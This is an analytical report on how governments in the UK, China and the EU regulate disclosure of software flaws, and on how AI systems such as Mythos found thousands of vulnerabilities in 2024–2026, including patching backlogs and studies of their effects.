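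The public learns little about which flaws GCHQ keeps and which it discloses. SecurityWeek noted in 2018 that GCHQ did not have to publish how many it kept, and the few cases reported since are hard to interpret. After the NCSC reported a major flaw to Microsoft, Lawfare suggested that GCHQ might have been keeping it until there were signs that someone else also knew about it. The disclosure would look the same if the NCSC had simply found the flaw and reported it. A parliamentary committee later described an incident in late 2022 in which GCHQ concluded that its equities process left it "no option" but to take some step to avoid an unacceptable security risk. The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* quotes the passage, but the committee's report redacts the step.

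More findings would give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) more equities decisions to inspect, but its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among duties it took on without extra funding. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

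### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on flaws in "network products" on 12 July 2021, which took effect on 1 September. A product provider that discovers a flaw, or hears of one from somebody else, must check it and assess the damage it could do (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). If the fault lies in a component from another supplier, the provider must tell that supplier immediately, according to Garrigues, a law firm. The provider must also report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, and then repair it and advise users.

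According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the report must give the product's name, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and reach. A skilled reader could work out from these details where to look for the flaw, though they don't amount to a working exploit. Because the deadline does not depend on whether a patch exists, the ministry will usually know about a flaw while every user is still exposed.

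China's rules are narrower than early press accounts suggested. The table of obligations by Han Kun Law Offices shows that the two-day reporting duty falls on providers, and HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* quotes an article of the rules that only "encourages" other finders to report flaws. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) said instead that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. It also said the rules forbid people to collect, sell or publish information on flaws, but in the wording given by The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021), they forbid only doing so "illegally". That wording leaves room for ordinary research, but researchers have to guess which research is legal.

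Article 9 of the rules does bar independent finders from publishing a flaw before it is fixed and from sharing details abroad with anyone but the vendor. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American company's router may tell the company but, on a plain reading, may not tell CERT/CC or warn the foreign hosting firms that received advance notice of the React flaw. The article allows earlier publication only if the industry and police ministries have first assessed the case. It also bans the release of tools made for attacking a flaw and requires police consent for any publication during major national events.

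The government soon showed that it expected more than the text required. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component used in business software worldwide, to the American foundation that maintains the component. According to Chinese press reports, the industry ministry learned of the flaw from someone else on 9 December and suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its threat-sharing platform for six months. Alibaba used the component but did not make it, so the two-day reporting duty probably did not apply. Other Chinese companies could still conclude that they should tell the ministry about any flaw they find.

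### Do Chinese reports reach hackers?

In the official part of the route, the industry ministry's database passes each report at the same time to the police ministry's network-security notification centre and the national internet emergency centre (CNCERT/CC), according to SESEC.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that CNCERT/CC passes vulnerability reports on to partners that include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The partners also include a security company and a university with past links to military hacking. This establishes that offensive organisations have a channel for receiving the reports, but not which ones they receive, how soon, or what they do with them.

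The claim that China uses the reports for attacks is an inference. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and that the increase probably reflected the first full year of the new rules. The timing fits, but China was also spending heavily on its own research into flaws, which could have produced the same increase. Neither study follows a particular flaw from a company's filing to an attack. Anyone deciding whether to tell a Chinese vendor about a flaw should still assume that the Ministry of State Security might see it, because a channel to the ministry exists and the vendor has no right to withhold the report.

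The rules' effect on the number of flaws that Chinese firms publish is harder to determine. The best recent data come from Mosk, who looked for a change around April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected American companies access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Mosk found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws, that the share published through independent CVE issuers did not change, and that more outside researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. If China had responded by tightening control, the firms should have published fewer flaws, and foreign researchers should have published a larger share through the independent issuers.

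This is decent evidence that there was no new clampdown in 2026. It doesn't show what changed when the rules took effect in September 2021, because the comparison begins years later, and any flaws that firms stopped publishing in 2021 would already be missing from the baseline. Public disclosures also don't show how many flaws reached the ministry but were never made public.

### The European Union's 24-hour warning

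The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers almost any product containing software that companies sell in the EU. Its reporting duty, in Article 14, applies from 11 September 2026, before most of the Act, and extends to products already on the market. The duty applies to an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used on a system without the owner's permission.

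A manufacturer that learns of such a flaw in its product has to file three reports:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | That attackers are exploiting the flaw and, where known, the member states where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any steps users can take |
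| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity and impact, what is known about the attacker, and details of the update |

A single online platform sends each report at the same time to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national computer emergency team of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. The national team then normally forwards the report to its counterparts in every member state where the product is sold, which for a popular phone means all 27.

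In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, several dozen security specialists signed an open letter warning that this forwarding would give dozens of government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws. They feared that intelligence agencies would use the list for surveillance, that hostile states would try to steal it, and that vendors rushing to meet the deadline would have less time for repairs. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, and for the reporting period to start only once a mitigation was available.

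Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline and added no such ban, but they did add ways to slow the spread of a report. The manufacturer can mark a notification as sensitive, and the national team may then delay forwarding it for as long as security strictly requires, for example during coordinated disclosure. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA receives only general information until the team releases the rest. The early warning needs very little technical detail, so the list would be less useful to a thief than the letter warned.

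Supporters of the Act can fairly add that every flaw on the list is already known to at least one attacker, so secrecy has partly failed, and that a national team that knows of the attacks can warn likely victims. But an exploit that one spy agency has used against twenty people is still mostly secret, and reporting it means considerably more people know about it. The safeguards rely on the judgement of the national team that receives the report first, and put no express limit on what that team's government may do with the contents. Member states also remain responsible for their own national security, so the Act does not govern what a French or German intelligence agency does with a zero-day it has found itself.

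### One flaw under several legal systems

Suppose an American AI developer finds a flaw in an open-source networking component and reports it to the maintainer. The component is used in a Chinese company's routers, a German company's factory controllers and a British company's medical devices. No attacks are known. The maintainer agrees to a 90-day embargo and tells all three companies on day 1 so they can prepare patches.

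The Chinese company must report the flaw by day 3 to the industry ministry, which copies the report to the police ministry's centre and CNCERT/CC. The German company doesn't have to report it to the authorities, because nobody is exploiting it. The British company has no duty under the equities process, because that process governs what officials do. If all goes to plan, Chinese officials will have known about the flaw for nearly three months by the time the patch comes out, while British and European officials may learn of it only when the public does. If the German company sees an attack on day 40, it must send an early warning by day 41, and national teams across the EU may soon learn of a flaw that the maintainer is still trying to keep quiet.

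The maintainer could leave the Chinese company out of the advance warning, but its routers would then have no patch ready on publication day, and many of their owners may live in Europe or Africa. Excluding companies by nationality might not work anyway, because the Chinese rules apply to providers operating in China, so a Western manufacturer with a business there may also have to report. The maintainer could instead warn no vendors and publish the fix for everyone at once. That would treat governments equally, but when this happened with Copy Fail, most Linux users were exposed on the day the exploit appeared. A shorter embargo would reduce the ministry's head start but give every vendor less time to test its patch.

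AI makes this choice more frequent and more lopsided. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China, so Mosk's Chinese firms had to search their code with weaker models while American firms used Mythos. The Chinese firms therefore depend more on outsiders to tell them about flaws in shared components, and once told, they have two days to report them. A coordinator could negotiate a handful of such flaws a year case by case, but with thousands it needs a standing rule on which vendors to tell early. No government can write that rule for everyone. The US government can decide whom Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, will notify, but it cannot release a Chinese vendor from its duty to report or a German one from the 24-hour deadline.

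## How AI systems went from single flaws to thousands, 2024 to mid-2026

In early October 2024 an AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, an open-source database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), which had built the agent with Google DeepMind, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release, so users were never at risk.

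The team had made the job easier by giving the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related problems. The agent ran tests, adjusted them when they failed and eventually produced an input that crashed the program. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one makes it crash, had missed the flaw, and missed it again when the team ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as its agent.

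Eighteen months later, Anthropic was counting its findings in thousands.

### Planted flaws, then real ones

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, measured some of the progress in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for automated systems that find and repair flaws. The organisers planted a known number of flaws in real open-source software. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 37% of them and patched 25%. In the final a year later, they found 54 of 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, up from one at the semifinal. Theori, the firm that later found Copy Fail, came third.

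DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put total spending in the competition's final at $359,000, of which less than a quarter went to language models. That came to about $152 for each task a system completed, such as proving that a flaw existed or patching one.

OpenSSL, the encryption library that had contained Heartbleed, was a harder target because experts had audited it for years. AISLE, a security company, found three of the four flaws that OpenSSL announced in September 2025. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits AISLE's researchers with all twelve flaws announced on 27 January 2026, including one found jointly with an outsider, and rates one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. Three of the twelve had been in the code for more than 25 years. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, AISLE's total had reached 20 by April, and OpenSSL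 had accepted the company's own fixes for ten. The claim that an AI system found the flaws and wrote the fixes is AISLE's own, since OpenSSL's list names people.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found, without custom tools, more than 500 validated high-severity flaws in open-source software, as SC Media's *Anthropic* reported. The company acknowledged that attackers could use the same ability and said it wanted defenders to have such tools first, according to Fortune (2026). But it released Opus 4.6 to the public on 5 February, relying on new monitoring to detect misuse.

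At that point Anthropic could still argue that the model helped defenders more than attackers. In tests on Firefox, Opus 4.6 turned flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and both exploits required some of the browser's protections to be removed. Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

### How a search works

Carlini and Cheng, of Anthropic's security research team, describe the method with colleagues in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), an account of the company's next model. Researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a serious flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or data from the internet gets a 5.

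Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each starting from a different file so that they do not all find the same flaw. Each copy reads the code for possible flaws and runs the program to test them. It either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw with a demonstration. Another copy then checks whether the flaw is real and important, which filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody. Human experts check the most serious reports, including their severity grades, before Anthropic contacts the maintainer.

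AI systems raised far fewer false alarms once they could run the program they were checking. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to find flaws just by reading Firefox's code, but got too many wrong answers to use the method widely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement to systems that test each suspected flaw and drop those they cannot reproduce.

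This works best for memory errors, because a checking tool can detect when a program accesses memory it should not. All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla from Opus 4.6 proved real. The tool can't detect a logic flaw like Copy Fail, because the program may run normally while doing something its designers never intended. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for such flaws, so people have to do more of the checking.

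Searching is cheap compared with that human work. Anthropic ran Mythos a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000, or under $20 a run on average. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and several dozen lesser findings. If "several dozen" means about forty, each finding cost roughly $500. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed.

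At those prices, a company can keep searching long after it has more reports than people can check. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws and is now limited by how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company had not trained it specifically to find or exploit flaws, and Anthropic's researchers attribute its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. In about a month of testing, they had found thousands of flaws they believed were of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

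More than 99% of the flaws had no patch, so Anthropic could not publish the details and outsiders could not check most of the claim. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its unreleased reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if the document is released later, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The hashes can therefore prove that Anthropic had a particular report in April, but not that the report was correct or that there were thousands of others.

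The larger change from Opus 4.6 was in exploitation. On the same set of patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos produced a working exploit in 181 attempts, compared with two for the older model. Several of these attempts could target the same flaw, so 181 is not a count of separate flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. A model released to everyone could have given an inexperienced criminal the same help.

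Anthropic therefore did not release Mythos to the public. The same day, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so that they could search their own software before attackers had anything comparable. By 22 May the project had about 50 partners, including the network companies Cisco and Cloudflare and at least one bank. Anthropic described the initial group as makers and maintainers of software essential to the internet and other infrastructure.

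Open-source projects were supposed to get access through Alpha-Omega, a security project of the Linux Foundation. But Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, signed a contract for access and then waited for weeks. Eventually someone else who had access scanned curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, for him.

In the first month or so, most partners each found hundreds of serious flaws, more than 10,000 between them. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were of high or critical severity. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Mythos rated 6,202 high or critical.

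Other companies were also searching for flaws. Before Mythos scanned curl, reports from three AI products had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in it. These were OpenAI's code scanner, Codex Security, and tools from AISLE and ZeroPath. Microsoft said that the number of patches it releases would "continue trending larger for some time". Anthropic cites this as a sign of faster repair, but it could equally be a sign that people were finding more flaws. Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos soon, so restricting access could give its partners only a temporary advantage.

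### What Firefox's 271 fixes involved

Mozilla has given the fullest account of what happens to such findings inside one organisation. On 21 April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities Mythos had found. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It later published a small sample of the reports, including some bugs that had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years.

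Mozilla credits the jump from 22 to 271 to both better models and better techniques. Between the two releases, it built its own search system on top of its fuzzing equipment. The system first used Opus 4.6 and had already found many serious bugs before Mozilla switched to Mythos.

Mozilla's staff still had to remove duplicates, decide how urgent each bug was, write a patch, have someone review it, test the result and manage the release. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. It shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423 bugs. Another 111 came from Mozilla's own searches, and about two-thirds of those were found with AI.

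Mozilla could do this because it has paid engineers, an existing testing system and control over its own release dates. A volunteer project may have none of these. CVE counts did not show most of the increase in fixes, because Mozilla groups bugs it finds itself under shared CVE numbers. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs.

Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It argued that a program like Firefox has a finite number of defects, so defenders can eventually find them all. It added that this depends on people still understanding the code, which may become harder as AI writes more of it.

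### Are the findings real, new and dangerous?

Stenberg's experience with curl was very different from Mozilla's. The Mythos report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl had already documented and one was an ordinary bug. On 11 May, Stenberg (2026) concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it did much better than earlier AI tools.

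By November, Stenberg's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl during 2026, roughly fifty of them after late May. Unless contributors had introduced most of those after the scan, Mythos had missed dozens of flaws. This counts against the argument that curl had unusually few flaws left to find after years of fuzzing and months of AI scans. In September, AISLE announced six more CVEs in curl and said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none of them.

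A better reply is that the scan was small. SecurityWeek noted that a third party ran it and sent Stenberg a report, so he had no chance to try again. It was a single review of curl's code, compared with a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Outside evidence also suggests that Mythos was an advance in other respects. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, but that test measures how well a model carries out an attack, and Stenberg's complaint was about finding flaws.

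Stenberg wrote that AI tools in general were significantly better than older code analysers at finding flaws, and that projects which did not use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find. If several ordinary AI tools can find what Mythos finds, restricting Mythos protects less than Anthropic hoped, and many more people will soon have flaws to report or sell.

How often reviewers accept AI reports varies a good deal. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity grade in 89% of 198 reports. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic applied the second figure to all 6,202 reports with those ratings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection assumes the unchecked reports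 are as accurate as the checked ones, which is doubtful if reviewers started with the most promising.

Maintainers can be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects at their request, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, rating all but one low severity. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the other four were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have created the flaw it warned about. The team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the rejections. Still, 41 of the 45 reports described something worth fixing.

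Experts disagree about severity. AISLE and Anthropic independently reported the same OpenSSL flaw in early 2026. OpenSSL rated it low because an attacker would need unusual conditions to use it, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1 out of 10, or critical. A count of "high and critical" flaws therefore depends heavily on who grades them. The curl maintainers grade every report, and Stenberg (2026) noted in *curl up 2026 summary* that the last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023.

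Sceptics also ask whether a model has found a well-known bug or merely remembered it from its training data. Carlini and colleagues answer that a flaw nobody knew about cannot have been in the training data. That argument holds for the exact flaw, but the model could have seen a similar one, fixed years earlier in related code, and recognised the pattern. Big Sleep's designers set out to use such similarities. Finding a flaw this way is weaker evidence of original reasoning, but the flaw is just as dangerous to users. It may also be easier for others to find, since they can train models on the same public code.

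The last dispute is over how many of the flaws an attacker could use. Mozilla rates a memory bug high based on how the program crashes and generally doesn't try to build an exploit. It says one such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the attacker must also get past the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. It prefers to assume that any of these bugs might be exploitable and spend the time fixing more of them. That is a sensible rule for a maintainer, but it means that the 180 bugs rated high can't each be counted as a way into someone's computer.

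Anthropic's results on exploitation were mixed. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos combined two, three or four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine, starting from an ordinary user's account. But several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no working attack from outside the machine, because other defences held. Anthropic also judged that a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, would be hard to exploit. None of these accounts gives the share of the thousands of findings that an attacker could exploit, the figure an official weighing an equities decision would most want to know.

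### A private stock of unpatched flaws

Even on the stricter figures, on 22 May Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws, rated high or critical, that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. No government has published how many it holds, but Healey estimated that the whole US stock in 2016 was probably in the dozens. The 10,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found are separate, because they were in the partners' own software and the partners could fix them.

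The comparison with governments is loose, because an agency that keeps a flaw usually wants to use it, while Anthropic intended to report the flaws it found and was waiting for people to check them. But users are exposed either way until a patch arrives, and anyone who stole Anthropic's files could exploit the unpatched flaws. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue showed how much damage one stolen exploit can do.

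Anthropic had also decided who could search first, favouring companies whose software many others rely on. This is a reasonable way to protect the most people quickly, but it meant that Cloudflare could examine its own systems with Mythos while Stenberg waited for access, and that companies outside the programme had to search with weaker tools. Unlike an agency subject to the VEP, Anthropic did not need a board to approve its choice of partners or the order in which it reported its 827 flaws.

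## Whether disclosure and patching kept up, April to November 2026

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes these counts on a dashboard it opened in May, so outsiders can follow the flaws from the time a model first flags them to the release of a fix. The dashboard covers only open-source code. Outsiders learn of flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products only when the partners publish them. The best evidence on those flaws is Mosk's November 2026 study.

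### From candidate to patch

Openwall (2026) archived the dashboard's headline figures for 22 May, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the numbers of bugs checked and acknowledged. The table compares these with the November figures.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Lost at this stage, May | Lost at this stage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
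| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | | |
| Checked by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 | 92% of candidates | 83% |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 9% of those checked | 6% |
| Reported after that check | 467 | 1,862 | 73% of those confirmed | 69% |
| Reported without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 | | |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | | |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 | 9% of reports | 29% |
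| Patched | 97 | 629 | 94% of reports | 88% |

In May the firms worked mostly on flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, and 90.6% of these 1,752 findings proved real. Checking is slow because a firm has to reproduce each flaw, grade it and write a report. Between May and November the firms checked about 190 findings a week, while Anthropic's models added about 640. The gap widened late in that period. On 8 October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 manual reviews. Less than four weeks later there were some 9,000 more candidates and only a few hundred more reviews.

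The backlog of confirmed flaws waiting to be reported also grew. In November, the firms had not reported 4,147 confirmed findings to maintainers, up from 1,259 in May. That overstates the backlog, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. But the company says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report many of the flaws they have confirmed.

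Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of the reports without the outside check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and sending them gets flaws to maintainers sooner, but it leaves maintainers to check the findings as well as write the patches. In November three of the dashboard's totals fell. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Some maintainers had therefore received the same bug more than once and wasted work checking it again.

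The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, which may be the clearest sign of strain. Maintainers have had less time to reply to recent reports, which explains part of the fall. Anthropic also paces its contact with maintainers according to how severe the flaws are and how many reports the maintainers already have.

Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. In May Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports concerned high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14%. They had patched only 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that is the time from report to fix, the average leaves out the slower cases that maintainers had not yet fixed.

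In May, 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE or a GitHub advisory, the code-hosting site's equivalent notice. The November dashboard's count of 733 identifiers is not comparable because it includes unpatched flaws and one flaw can have two identifiers.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a harsher view of the same data. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability intelligence, calls the outcome a "staggering failure" and puts the number of fixes at 217. That figure counts the entries marked as fixed in the ledger, the dashboard's list of individual findings, while the dashboard's headline total is 629. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. It also reads a jump in ledger duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were fixing the flaws during the wait.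 But in the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a bug that matches another of its own findings, so the jump reflects Anthropic's record-keeping more than rediscovery. VulnCheck's main complaint still holds, since even 629 patches is only one for every eight reports.

### What happens when reports outrun fixes

Between 22 May and 2 November the number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532. That is about 150 reports and 23 fixes a week. A simple model shows what those rates do to the 90-day deadline. It rests on four assumptions:

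- Both rates stay constant.
- The backlog starts at 1,500 open reports, the approximate figure on 22 May.
- Every report needs a fix.
- Each open report is equally likely to be the next one fixed.

The backlog then grows by 127 reports a week. Each week, a given report's chance of being fixed is 23 divided by the number of open reports, which falls as the backlog grows. If B reports are open when it arrives and B′ are open 90 days later, the chance that it is still unpatched by then is (B/B′) raised to the power 23/127.

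| Date of report | Open reports that day | Open reports 90 days later | Chance of no patch by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,500 | 3,130 | 88% |
| 20 August 2026 | 3,130 | 4,770 | 93% |
| 2 November 2026 | 4,480 | 6,110 | 95% |
| 22 May 2027 | 8,120 | 9,760 | 97% |

Most new reports would still miss day 90 even if maintainers worked much faster. If they doubled their output to 46 fixes a week from November, the share missing it would fall from 95% to 89%. If they fixed 150 a week, matching arrivals, the backlog would stop growing, but 65% of new reports would still miss day 90 because maintainers would also have 4,480 older ones to fix. Fixing reports strictly in order of arrival would be worse for new ones. At 23 fixes a week, a report sent on 22 May would wait about 65 weeks behind the 1,500 ahead of it.

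The model is crude because the 680 projects actually have separate queues, and some clear theirs in days while others never start. Some reports are also wrong and need no fix, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers ship without an advisory. All of this makes the real percentages uncertain, and the wrong reports and missed patches probably make them lower.

A cruder check doesn't require a model. All 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were more than five months old on 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, 967 (61%) would still have had no patch. The true number could be smaller if many of the 1,596 were duplicates that Anthropic later stopped counting. By comparison, vendors fixed 95.5% of Project Zero's reports in time.

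On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high and critical flaws had passed the 90-day limit without becoming public, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. These flaws had not been patched on time either, although the threat of publication is supposed to make maintainers meet the deadline.

### Companies that had Mythos

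Companies searching their own code have fewer hand-offs between finding a flaw and fixing it. Mosk studies whether early access to Mythos changed how many flaws a company published, how quickly it fixed them and how many of them attackers exploited.

Mosk uses the 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database, and assigns each flaw to the companies whose products it affects. The group with access consists of Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms barred from access for the whole period. Mosk compares the change in monthly disclosures at the two groups between October 2025 and September 2026, controlling for fixed differences between companies and for shocks that hit all of them in the same month. This isolates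 the effect of access only if disclosures at the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate.

On that basis, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws a month for a company that had averaged 29. The table converts the study's logarithmic estimates into approximate percentages.

| Test | Estimated change in published flaws |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, against 267 Chinese companies | +119% |
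| Allowing companies with access their own growth trend | +99% |
| Against only the 27 best-known Chinese technology companies | about +90% |
| Separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February | +63% |
| Against 26 large companies outside China, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Pretending that the launch happened a year earlier | −3%, no detectable effect |

The evidence that disclosures increased looks solid. Dropping any one of the thirteen companies still leaves a large and statistically significant increase, and other statistical methods suited to such a small group also find an effect. The size of the increase is much less certain. The Chinese companies averaged less than one published flaw a month each, so they are not a close match for Microsoft. The 26 large companies outside China are a better match, but Mosk had to stop that comparison after two months because some of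 them may have joined Glasswing when it expanded in June. Disclosures rose most after the expansion, which may explain part of the gap between the 40% and 119% estimates.

High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as flaws that a test can confirm. Credited finds by the companies' own teams rose from 4 a month per company to 32. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54, and most of that increase came from people with no credited find in 2024. A security team at one of these companies therefore had many more flaws to handle, both from its own model and from outsiders.

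The averages don't show how unevenly the work was distributed among companies. Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September. Over the same periods, Google went from 70 a month to 671. JPMorganChase published none. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 a month to 719.

Outside researchers also turned towards other companies' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and estimates that, after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Few researchers specialise that heavily, so the numbers are small, but the shift means more reports go to vendors that may not have Mythos to help handle them.

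### Did those companies slow down?

To check whether vendors were fixing flaws more slowly, Mosk used those reported by the Zero Day Initiative, because it records when it reported each one and when the fix came out. Companies with access to Mythos took no longer than before to fix them, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams had no access to Mythos, still typically shipped fixes for flaws in these companies' software within a day of publication.

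This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the measure covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and published, and so misses any report that stalled before then. The study also tested the share of reports fixed within 90 days, but that estimate is too imprecise to be useful. Before the launch, the companies with access had met the limit for only 28% of the initiative's reports, and the estimate is compatible with a fall to zero.

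Partners also published far fewer flaws than they said they had found. The 36 extra flaws a month at each of thirteen companies total about 470, while Glasswing partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. At 470 a month, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months. The comparison is unfair to the partners because the 10,000 came from about 50 organisations and because cloud providers often repair their own services without requesting a CVE. Still, Mosk concedes that the limit on fixing capacity may show up among undisclosed flaws.

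The study has other limits. Anthropic did not choose the companies at random, and the Chinese companies work under stricter disclosure rules. The study compares Mythos with whatever other AI tools companies had, so it does not measure the effect of AI in general. CVE records also cannot show whether users installed the fixes.

### What attackers did with the extra disclosures

Attackers can also learn where to look from every published flaw. Mosk found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of publication, and that this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. The number of flaws exploited within three months of publication did not change relative to the large companies outside China, staying at about 6.5 a month for the whole group.

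The model may mostly have found flaws that attackers were not using, which would explain why the total grew and the exploited share shrank. The results do not show that defenders fixed flaws before attackers could use them. That should have reduced zero-day attacks on these companies' products, but Mosk found no fall. The study's abstract goes further than these results support, concluding that AI helped defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them". The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate rise in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling. Attackers active in mid-2026 may also have been using zero-days prepared long before.

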